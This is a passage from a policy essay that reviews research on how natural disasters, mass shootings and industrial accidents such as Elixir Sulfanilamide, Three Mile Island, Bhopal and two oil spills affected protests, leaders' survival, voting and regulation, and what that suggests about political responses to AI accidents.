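The evidence on protests comes from press counts of peaceful anti-government gatherings of more than 100 people. In the most autocratic countries, each additional disaster went with about 2% more protests. In the most democratic ones, disasters as such made no difference, but deaths did, according to this relationship:

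ln(protests + 1) = 0.0118 × ln(deaths + 1) + other factors

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and adding one keeps the formula defined for years with no protests or no deaths. If deaths rise tenfold, ln(deaths + 1) rises by about 2.3. Multiplying that by 0.0118 gives 0.027, so the number of protests plus one rises by about 2.75%. A country with the average number of protests in the data, 0.57 a year, would have 0.04 more, or one extra protest for every 23 years in which deaths were ten times higher. Even a jump from no deaths to 10,000 would add less than a fifth of a protest in the same year.

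The effect of deaths on protests in democracies is tiny and may not exist. Quiroz Flores and Smith also ran two models that treat protests as a count, which suits data with many zeros. In those models, deaths had no detectable effect in democracies, but disasters still had an effect in autocracies.

They also followed 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004 and estimated how various conditions changed the leaders' risk of losing office. Five disasters in a year, with no deaths, raised an autocrat's risk by about 20% and cut a democratic leader's by about 7%. If 10,000 people died as well, the democratic leader's risk nearly doubled, while the autocrat's barely changed.

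Tolls that high occur in only about 0.2% of years in democracies. The same estimates imply that a year with 100 disaster deaths would raise a democratic leader's risk by about 39% compared with a year without any. That figure is suspect because it depends on using the logarithm of deaths, which makes the early deaths count for much more than the later ones. A different curve might fit the data about as well.

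A disaster's death toll also depends partly on the government. Governments that enforce building codes and run decent emergency services lose fewer people in an earthquake of the same size. A government that lets 10,000 people die is probably failing in other ways too, and voters may be removing it for those failures.

Smirnov, Steinwand and colleagues, in *Climate Impacts, Political Institutions, and Leader Survival*, avoided this problem by using rainfall, which no government controls. They compared leaders from 1950 to 2010 under very low and very high rainfall. For the most autocratic leaders, heavy rain raised the chance of leaving office by regular means within four years from 9.6% to 20.4%. For the most democratic leaders, the chance barely changed, from 62.4% to 60.6%.

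"Regular means" covers elections and term limits, but in an autocracy it also covers a junta replacing its figurehead. Smirnov and colleagues suggest that ruling circles sacrifice a leader to prevent something worse. They found no clear effect of rain on coups, revolutions and other irregular exits, though they had only 251 cases. On this evidence, heavy rain causes some autocrats to lose office while their regimes survive. Drought had no clear effect on any kind of exit. That fits Birkland's view that sudden harm gets more attention than slow harm, although the drought estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

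A party can replace a prime minister and stay in power, so *Natural Disasters and Government Turnover* (Ahlerup 2013) looks instead at whether the executive passed to a party with a different ideology. This happened in 34% of the 212 elections studied, which were for directly elected executives in 58 countries between 1976 and 2007. Each additional disaster in the election year raised the chance by about three percentage points. The effect was clear only in weaker democracies, which roughly matches Quiroz Flores and Smith's finding for leaders.

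Ahlerup also found that disasters did not seem to hurt coalition governments, possibly because voters can't easily tell which party to blame when several share power. If so, the result supports the idea that people have to blame somebody in particular before an accident turns into a political crisis. The sample is small, though, especially once coalitions are separated from other governments. In the raw figures, governments changed slightly less often in elections with a disaster that year (33.5%) than in those without (35%). Disasters appear to hurt governments only after adjusting for differences between countries and years.

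### How voters judge governments after disasters

Comparing the places a disaster hit with the places it missed is a better way to find out what voters think than the cruder method of comparing whole countries. In September 1965 Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans before a mayoral election, and the mayor's opponent accused him of preparing badly. The mayor won, but with a smaller share of the vote than in the previous election. Ahlerup notes that his share fell by almost the same amount in flooded and unflooded areas. Results from the flooded areas alone would have suggested that the hurricane had lost him votes.

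Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller made the same sort of comparison for the German floods of August 2002, after which Gerhard Schröder narrowly won re-election. They estimated in 2011 that the government's response had raised the vote share of his Social Democrats by about seven percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none remained in 2009.

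Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra showed in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about 15 dollars of later damage. This gives politicians good reason to spend too little on flood defences and generously on relief. Quiroz Flores and Smith instead expect democratic leaders to prepare well, because those who prepare badly will face more deaths. Smirnov and colleagues agree, arguing that heavy rain hardly threatens democratic leaders, which suggests that democracies do prepare. Both pressures may be real, since voters can easily see a high death toll but rarely notice a disaster that someone prevented.

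The political damage from a disaster also depends on whether voters can tell bad luck from bad government. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves studied American counties from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage that neither could have stopped, but reacted much more strongly to how the politicians responded. When a governor asked for federal help and the president refused, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. A study of Houston after its 2001 flood similarly found that voters were willing to punish the mayor if they held the local government responsible for poor preparation.

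Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels judged voters much more harshly. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They calculated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the beach counties that November, even though he could not have prevented the attacks. In 2018 Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined fatal shark attacks and presidential elections across American history and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. They also argued that the 1916 result depended on choices such as which counties to count as beach counties. Achen and Bartels stood by their conclusion.

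The dispute over shark attacks matters for any minister facing an accident. If voters punish governments for any misfortune, an innocent government will suffer as much as a negligent one, but if they judge the response, a government can still influence its standing after the accident. Achen and Bartels also found that voters punished presidents' parties for droughts and very wet periods, which supports the case for blind punishment. Still, the work of Gasper and Reeves suggests that the response usually matters more.

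Kindsmüller (2022), in *A chance to win or lose it all*, reviewed the research on democracies and concluded that both practical aid and symbolic gestures make a government more popular after a natural disaster. The gestures seem to work better than the aid, but they have less effect on people who know a lot about politics.

### Repression and reform after disasters

A government can survive a disaster and still change how it rules. It might relax its control because it needs help from charities and local groups, or tighten it because the emergency provides an excuse. Research since 2019 has found examples of both.

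Pfaff (2019), in *Assessing the risk of pre-existing grievances in non-democracies*, studied up to 112 non-democracies between 1976 and 2013. On average, disasters did not make an increase in repression more likely, but they did where economic inequality had been rising or people had already been protesting. This resembles Omelicheva's finding about instability, in that the state of the country before the disaster accounts for much of what happens afterwards.

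In *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) used experts' ratings of 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and found that disasters were associated with slight improvements in political freedom. In years with at least one disaster, freedom of expression was about 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratings for civil society rose by a similar amount. Elections changed much less. The gains faded within three or four years, so a disaster may create only a brief opportunity for reform.

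These gains might partly reflect changes in reporting. The disaster records rely on reports from the press, aid agencies and governments, and a country with a freer press is likely to report more of its floods. If censorship eases one year, more disasters may enter the database that year, making it look as though the disasters led to the greater freedom. Rydén and colleagues counted events instead of deaths because badly governed countries tend to have higher death tolls, but this does not remove the reporting problem.

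Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, studied island countries between 1950 and 2020 and reached a gloomier conclusion, that storms lowered a standard measure of democracy by about 4% in the following year. Islands suit this kind of study because a big storm can hit most of the population at once, while in a large country it affects only one region. The researchers explain the decline as a kind of bargain in which the government provides generous relief, people don't rebel, and the government takes more power.

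Their historical example is Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930. Three and a half weeks later, a hurricane killed 2,000 people in the capital. Trujillo organised relief promptly. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and gave him sweeping powers. Martial law lasted until 1934, by which time he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.

The two recent results do not necessarily conflict, because small islands differ from the average country. Rahman, Anbarci and colleagues (2017), in *The shocking origins of political transitions*, had already found that earthquakes have two opposing effects on political change. One pushes countries towards democracy, apparently because people hold the government responsible for the damage. An average over many countries can hide large movements in both directions. The Trujillo case also shows that good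 relief, which helps a leader keep office, isn't always good for the people who receive it.

### From natural disasters to AI accidents

After a flood, people who want someone to blame have to choose mainly among public officials, but after an AI accident they can also blame the developer and whoever chose to use the system. Kindsmüller's review covers only natural disasters, which it distinguishes from hostile acts such as terrorism and from failures of society's own institutions and technology. An AI accident belongs in the last group, so a government cannot assume that voters will respond to it as they do to a natural disaster.

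Ahlerup's result for coalitions suggests that governments fare better when blame is shared, and after an AI accident the developer could share it. That advantage may disappear if a regulator approved the system or a ministry bought it, but the natural-disaster studies can't show whether it does.

The mechanism that endangers autocrats is less likely to carry over to AI accidents, because it depends on crowds of displaced people and most AI accidents would not drive anyone from their home. An accident that cut off electricity or water to a capital city might. The evidence that death tolls hurt democratic leaders is relevant to an AI accident that kills many people, but much less useful for one that empties bank accounts. The nearest evidence for that case is probably Healy and Malhotra's 2010 finding that American voters punished the president's party for the economic damage done by tornadoes.

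Voters' appreciation of visible help after a disaster should carry over fairly well to AI accidents, since someone who has lost a week's income needs money whether the cause was a flood or a software failure. Their indifference to preparedness should carry over too. Testing an AI system thoroughly before a government office adopts it is a form of preparedness, so a minister who pays for it can expect few votes in return.

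Because EM-DAT has a low threshold for including disasters, the typical disaster in these studies is a fairly ordinary flood or storm, of a kind the country has seen before and has routines for handling. A country's first large AI accident would be new, and novelty is part of what gives an event signal value. Weak average effects from familiar disasters therefore don't rule out a strong effect from an unfamiliar one. But the novelty of an accident is no reason to expect a fragile regime's other problems to stop mattering.

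Statistics on industrial and transport accidents would be a closer match. Smirnov and colleagues included technological disasters in one check, but only to make sure that these were not distorting the results for rain and drought. EM-DAT records technological disasters as well as natural ones, so researchers should be able to repeat Quiroz Flores and Smith's analysis on them. The most useful version would separate accidents at state-run sites from those at private ones. If leaders lost office more often after accidents at state-run sites than after accidents at private sites with similar death tolls, that would be good evidence that having a company to blame protects the government.

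## Statistical studies of whether shocking events change law

Several studies of whether shocks change law include cases where the law stayed the same. These studies give little support to the idea that a big enough disaster will force reform. Shocks do get politicians' attention, but how politicians respond seems to depend largely on what they already wanted and who is pressing them.

### Natural disasters and safety policy

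*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters led to better policy in 85 countries. It used governments' periodic grades of their own progress on the 22 tasks in the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international plan that governments adopted in 2005 to reduce the damage from natural hazards. The grades ran from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive).

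The researchers subtracted each country's average grade for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015. They compared this change with the number of disasters in 2007–2011 and the harm they did. A flood that shocks one country may be routine in another, so they divided each disaster figure by the country's long-run average. Australia lost 21 people to floods and storms, nearly three times its usual toll, while Canada lost 15, less than half its usual toll. Neither country's grade changed much.

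About three quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those that had suffered unusually badly improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. The result was much the same whether the researchers measured deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of disasters.

The main weakness is that governments graded themselves. Most of the graders were officials in disaster planning, and nobody outside verified the grades. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that officials had little reason to cheat, since no money or penalty depended on the result. But even honest grades could mislead. A bad flood may show officials that their warning system never worked, so they might lower the grade in the same year that they pass a law to fix it.

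The study's timing is a bigger problem for anyone interested in policy windows. If a government reformed its flood defences in 2009 because of a flood in 2008, that would have raised its starting grade and made its later improvement look smaller. The study is therefore better at detecting slow reforms than quick ones.

The grades are also very broad. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster, yet it set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012. Chile, where economic losses were also far above average, reported the second-largest improvement of any country. So the study is good evidence that disasters don't generally improve disaster policy as a whole, but much weaker evidence on whether they lead to a new statute or agency in one industry.

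Cities seem to respond more than countries do. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) found that economic losses from disasters led cities to do more about the type of disaster that had just happened and about preparedness in general, but only in countries with greater capacity to adapt. More frequent disasters reduced action against other types of hazard, so preparing for a repeat of the last disaster may reduce preparation for a different one.

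Research on climate policy has mostly found no effect. Rowan's *Extreme weather and climate policy* found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters between 1990 and 2018 led to reforms aimed at limiting climate change. He looked at the three years after each event and saw no increase even in fairly easy measures such as climate finance, according to *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022). *There is little evidence extreme weather events spur political action* (Wappenhans, Valentim and colleagues, 2024) found that extreme weather in nine European countries did not shift political attention towards environmental policy. Lauri Peterson found a partial exception in highly functioning democracies, which did respond to disasters although countries in general did not, according to the MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?*

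Climate policy is a hard test of whether shocking events change law, because cutting one country's emissions does little to protect it from the next storm. An AI accident would usually be much more closely linked to a rule that might have prevented it.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

American gun policy allows a sharper test because states write most of the gun laws and mass shootings hit them more or less at random. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They counted incidents in which someone shot dead at least four people, excluding gang violence, other crime and most family killings. They then compared changes in legislation in states that had a shooting with changes over the same period in states that did not. This controls for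 national trends and lasting differences between states.

A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15% in the following year, or 2.4 bills in the average state. About one bill in six became law over the whole study period. If the extra bills passed at that rate, ten mass shootings would lead to about four extra laws.

Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13% of gun deaths, so legislators were responding to something other than total harm. By a rough estimate, 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. This disparity fits Birkland's point about concentrated harm.

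The laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, not significant |
| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more, not significant |
| Laws that loosened restrictions | 115% more | Fewer, not significant |
| Laws that tightened restrictions | No significant change | No significant change |

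Texas, for instance, responded to a shooting at Santa Fe High School by expanding a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons. One Republican legislator argued that armed people are stopped by other armed people.

The figures on loosening and tightening are less solid than those on bills. Luca and colleagues paid people to classify the laws from short summaries, without telling them the state or year. Two people read each summary, and they disagreed about nearly half the laws. The analysis uses only the 37% of laws that both readers classified the same way, as either looser or tighter. The gap between the parties in the total number of laws enacted could also be due to chance.

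The most natural explanation, which fits only half of the evidence, is that a shock helps those in power pass laws they already wanted. A shooting draws attention to guns, and the majority party uses the opportunity to pass its own proposals. Democratic legislatures generally favoured stricter laws, but they did not clearly pass more of them after a shooting. The estimates are imprecise and could have missed a real increase. Or Democrats may have lacked organised support, since gun-control groups in those years had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights group. A shock may therefore have this effect only when there is both a willing majority and an organised group pushing it to act.

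Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun-control advocates to become better organised and to have specific policies ready whenever the issue made the news. If he is right and organisation matters this much, the same analysis of more recent years should show more tightening of gun laws.

A deadly enough shooting might also overcome a party's preferences. After shootings that killed at least ten people, legislatures controlled by either party passed more laws that tightened restrictions. But this result comes from only 11 observations, too few to rely on.

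Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened. Republicans were also the party most likely to loosen gun laws after a shooting, so voters did not necessarily move in the same direction as the law.

### Separating attention from severity

Luca and colleagues found that an extra hour of evening news coverage about guns after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. This doesn't prove that the coverage led to the bills, because deadlier shootings get more coverage and might prompt more bills anyway. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers need something that changes how much coverage an event gets but is unrelated to how bad it was.

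Two storms in India show how competing news can affect disaster relief. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people on the day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, a similar storm had killed 250 people when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which made the victims eligible for relief.

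Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether competing news reduced U.S. relief for about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games were on and by how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three items. The Olympics don't make an earthquake abroad less severe, so lower need can't explain any fall in relief during the Games.

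Disasters during the Olympics were about five percentage points less likely to be on the news and about six points less likely to receive American relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

Eisensee and Strömberg then estimated the effect of news coverage on relief by dividing the change in relief by the change in coverage. When the top three news items took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about four percentage points and its chance of relief by about three. If the lost coverage caused the lost relief, about three in four of the disasters that lost coverage also lost relief. A fuller version of this calculation gave 68%, with a wide margin of error.

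That figure applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news only when little else is happening. Whatever the coverage, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to get relief and many small disasters would have got none. Across all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points.

The Olympics may distract officials as well as journalists. Eisensee and Strömberg's result held when they dropped the four Games that had caused the most political trouble, but the concern still has some force. The Olympic figures alone imply that losing a news story reduces the chance of relief by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible, so either chance inflated that estimate or the Games also affected relief in some other way. The estimate based on news minutes is more believable, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to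 chance.

Television coverage also strongly favoured sudden disasters. A food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of being covered. This is good evidence that slow harm gets less attention, and it shows that the neglect can affect what a government does.

However, approving disaster relief is much easier than passing a law. An ambassador could declare a disaster within days and at first release at most $25,000. A bill has to wait for the legislature to meet and then survive months of opposition. News coverage has usually faded by then, so attention alone is less likely to decide whether the bill passes.

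### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

Somebody has to keep an issue alive after news coverage fades. Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a 14-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation, while the accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results.

Earthquakes appear to have influenced US policy more than hurricanes have. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, lists 16 laws, programmes and studies that he links to earthquakes, most of them in California. They range from stronger school buildings after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933 to hospital repairs after the Northridge earthquake of 1994. He found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much. Congress set up a national programme to reduce earthquake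 damage in 1977 but did not set up a similar one for wind until 2004.

Birkland also compared what witnesses discussed in testimony to Congress. Witnesses on hurricanes mainly discussed disaster relief, whether or not they mentioned a particular storm. Witnesses on earthquakes focused on relief only when they discussed a specific earthquake, and otherwise mostly discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. People were therefore arguing for preventing earthquake damage even when there was no recent disaster to discuss.

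Those people were mainly scientists and engineers. Seismologists founded a professional society after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, while local boosters were still playing down the danger. By the 1970s a large community of specialists had research, proposals and allies in government, including President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press. They could even use disasters in other countries. Birkland traces two Californian laws of 1986 to the previous year's earthquake in Mexico City. Far fewer experts worked on hurricanes, and they had little influence on policy.

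The earthquake and hurricane cases also differed in ways besides organisation. Earthquakes come without warning, which makes people dread them more, and several large ones struck the same state. Engineers can make buildings safer against earthquakes, whereas protection from hurricanes often means restricting where people can build, which is unpopular. Birkland's comparison can't show how much each of these differences mattered. He also matched laws to earthquakes by judgement, and some of the laws might have passed anyway. The comparison is most useful for explaining how a shock becomes a law, which the larger statistical studies mostly leave out.

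### Applying the findings to AI accidents

The gun study's method would work for some AI accidents but not others. A self-driving taxi crash happens in one state, so researchers could compare that state's legislation with other states', but a failure in a chatbot used nationwide would leave no unaffected states to compare. The method would miss any response that all the states shared, just as Luca and colleagues' estimates leave out national reactions to the most famous shootings.

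Competing news could still provide a test, because the amount of it depends on when an accident happens, not where. But Eisensee and Strömberg needed a list that included disasters television had ignored, which made up about nine in ten of their entries. Public collections of AI incidents are a poor substitute because they depend on press coverage. Confidential reports to regulators would make a better list, if governments let researchers use them. Sidhu and colleagues note that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

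These findings don't all apply equally well to AI accidents. The effect of attention is most relevant to decisions officials can make quickly under existing powers, such as opening an investigation or suspending a government contract. An accident during a war or an election may well lead to fewer of these decisions than the same accident in a quiet week.

Amplification probably carries over to AI too, but its direction is harder to predict. American parties had settled positions on guns long before most of the shootings in the study, while many politicians are still working out what they think about AI. An accident could therefore change what they want as well as how urgently they pursue it. Those who already favour rapid development may respond by promoting more AI. For example, after an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, a government might pay for AI systems to defend hospitals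 and leave the rules for developers unchanged.

Birkland's findings suggest looking at who has a proposal ready, but readiness is harder to judge in AI because the industry changes so quickly. A building code that engineers drafted ten years before an earthquake would probably still suit the buildings that fell down, but an AI bill written two years before an accident may not cover the kind of system that failed. The bill's supporters would have to keep rewriting it to have it ready when an accident happened.

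## Industrial accidents that changed regulation

Supporters of a stronger American drug law spent more than four years rewriting their bill before the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937 helped them pass it. The poisonings are one of the best-documented cases of an industrial disaster changing regulation, but like the other famous cases below, they can't show how often that happens.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

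In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that was very effective against streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its safety, which no law required it to test. It sent out 633 shipments. Many of the people who died were children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), by the toxicologist Paul Wax, puts the death toll at 105.

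The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could seize the bottles only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA could not legally have seized it.

A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Patent medicine makers fought the bill, as did apple growers, who feared stricter limits on insecticide residues. Most newspapers ignored it, apparently because they depended on advertisements for the products it would regulate. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it when people began to die. Congress then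 added a section that barred companies from selling a new drug until they had shown the government that it was safe. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938, eight months after the first reports of deaths.

Cavers thought that some new law was likely even without the accident, and that the real fight was over how strong it would be. He also thought the disaster might well have happened under any of the earlier versions of the bill, which would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug but would not have required anyone to test it first. In 1933 the drafters had kept the old system of catching offenders after the event, and Cavers believed Congress would never have accepted general licensing. The deaths therefore both sped up a finished bill and made a form of licensing possible for new drugs. Kingdon's theory, in which reformers use a crisis to pass what they already wanted,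 explains most of the act but not the licensing of new drugs, which was its most important section.

Cavers, writing soon after the bill passed, remembered that the public had hardly known it existed. The *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. Yet the usual explanation is that the public was outraged and Congress responded. The FDA's own history, *Part II*, credits public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin call this explanation the "tragedy narrative" in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) and treat it as a common assumption that needs examining.

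Both accounts can be right if people knew about the deaths but not the bill. In that case somebody had to connect the two, and the evidence suggests that the FDA and its parent department did. Carpenter makes this argument in a 2010 history of the agency, which Keith Whittington reviewed in Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*. The press at first played down the deaths as a story about black southerners treating venereal disease. Then Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, distributed photographs of a white six-year-old who had died after taking the elixir for a sore throat. Gaw (2015), in *Drugs that will take little lives*, adds that Wallace's report to Congress included the photograph and a letter from the girl's mother, and that legislators redrafted the stalled bill from it.

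Massengill's owner insisted that his firm had made no manufacturing error and bore no responsibility. This was true in a narrow sense, and it helped his opponents. Because the company had mostly obeyed the law, the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, could argue that the law itself was at fault. If the company had broken the law, Congress could have left the matter to the courts.

Opposition continued even after a hundred deaths. In spring 1938 the apple growers persuaded a House committee to let any one of more than 80 federal district courts block a regulation nationwide. Wallace said keeping the 1906 law would be better than accepting that, and the two chambers did not agree on a weaker version until June. The FDA also lost control of drug advertising to another agency.

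The act is still the basis of American drug regulation. Congress strengthened it in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mainly in Europe. The FDA had used its powers under the 1938 act to keep thalidomide off the American market. Ballentine notes that the 1962 amendments were also already pending when the disaster happened.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

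The accident at Three Mile Island began with a fault that the mathematician John Kemeny called unimportant in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979). Pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. An instrument in the control room showed that the valve had closed. The operators did not realise the reactor was losing cooling water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

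The Three Mile Island accident caused almost no physical harm. The two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. But about 140,000 people left their homes after official advice changed abruptly from day to day. In his history *Three Mile Island* (2004), J. Samuel Walker titles his chapter on the Thursday "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and his chapter on the Friday "Going to Hell in a Handbasket". *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had also opened 12 days before the accident.

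Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission chaired by John Kemeny. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reported on 30 October, seven months after the accident. It put much of the blame on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finding the agency so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given priority to safety. The NRC could label a fault that affected many plants "generic" and then license each plant without requiring a fix. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the five-member structure but replaced the chairman and gave the post more power.

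New rules followed on operator training, control-room instruments, emergency drills and other matters. Some extended existing measures. The NRC had authorised inspectors who live near the plants in 1977, and after the accident it put at least two at every site. Congress passed no landmark statute, which is presumably why Birkland judged the results less concrete than those of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Industry engineers who had to retrain every operator would probably have disagreed. The NRC already had broad powers, so it could make most of the changes without Congress.

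The more unusual result was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up within nine months of the accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* says this followed the Kemeny commission's call for the industry to develop its own standards of excellence. INPO sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant and reports privately to the plant's management. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, sums up the motive, which was that one bad operator could ruin all the others because the public did not distinguish between them.

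Pressure from INPO, a private body, had little effect at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the public regulator, the NRC, acted. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years. In 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board bluntly that its management had failed, and top executives soon left.

AI companies might have a similar motive after a serious accident, since few people would know which company's model was running the system that failed. But they would find it harder to cooperate, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods. American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing each other how they ran their plants.

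US electricity companies began cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, because demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and costs were rising. The accident made reactors harder to build, and the NRC approved no new ones until 2012. It is often blamed for ending reactor construction in the United States, but nobody can say how many of the later cancellations would have happened anyway.

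### Bhopal and the right to know

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked methyl isocyanate gas over the crowded neighbourhoods around it. Several thousand people died, and estimates of the eventual toll run to 15,000 or more. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a toxic leak at the West Virginia plant sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Nobody died, but the leak made it much harder to argue that Bhopal reflected a problem specific to India.

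Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal. The act required factories to tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they held. It also required them to report their annual releases of certain chemicals for a public national register, but it did not limit those releases.

Unions and environmental groups had been campaigning for a right to know since the 1970s, and several states and cities, including New Jersey and Philadelphia, already had such laws. The campaigners' allies in Congress attached the federal version to a bill that most members wanted to pass in some form, the renewal of the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste.

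Lawmakers could also require companies to tell neighbors what chemicals they stored without settling what had caused the Bhopal disaster. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while its critics blamed bad maintenance and out-of-service safety equipment. A rule about valves or refrigeration would have depended on who was right. Disclosure rules could be useful for AI for the same reason, since the cause of an accident may stay in dispute for years. California's SB 53 also relies heavily on disclosure.

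The register has lasted. Reported releases fell by almost half in its first decade, although companies measured their own releases and some of the fall probably came from changes in how they counted. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency let many factories report less, and in 2009 Congress reversed the change. By then journalists, investors and residents were used to having the figures, so the law had defenders it had lacked when it passed.

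Rules to prevent chemical accidents took longer. In 1990, Congress ordered them and created a board to investigate such accidents. That was six years after Bhopal, well beyond the two years Birkland usually allows for an event to have its effect. The board did not start work until 1998.

### Two oil spills

The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In April 2010, a blowout at the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The second spill was about 12 times as large, according to the lower of the two main estimates, which a federal court adopted. The smaller spill nevertheless led to the stronger law, so severity alone did not determine the response.

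Less than 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which had passed its final votes in both chambers without opposition. The act raised the limits on shipowners' liability, made up to a billion dollars per spill available from a fund, and required tankers to have double hulls. Congress had argued over the liability rules since the 1970s. It had created the fund in 1986 but had not passed the law needed to spend from it.

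The bill had stalled over whether federal law should override stricter state laws and whether the country should join international treaties that capped shipowners' liability. George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, came from the coastal state of Maine and had long wanted states to keep their own rules. After the spill, his side won both arguments. More spills, including three in American waters within about a day in June 1989, helped keep up the pressure. The double-hull rule survived its very long transition period, and the last single-hulled tankers had to stop carrying oil in American waters by 2015.

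The quickest change after Deepwater Horizon was to the regulator. The Minerals Management Service had collected royalties from oil companies while also policing their safety, which gave it a reason to keep them drilling. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency, and its director left a few days later. By October 2011, separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue. The administration also suspended deepwater drilling for several months and tightened the rules on well design.

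Congress did much less. The House narrowly passed a bill on drilling safety and liability in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. In November the Republicans, most of whom had opposed the bill, won control of the House. The one major statute that followed, in 2012, sent most of the fines to the Gulf states for restoration and did not deal with drilling safety. The interior department did not issue the main new rule on controlling wells until 2016, six years after the blowout. The Trump administration loosened it in 2019, and the Biden administration put some of it back in 2023.

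Several things could explain the difference:

- Reformers in 1989 had an almost complete bill, whereas in 2010 they had to write much of theirs that summer.
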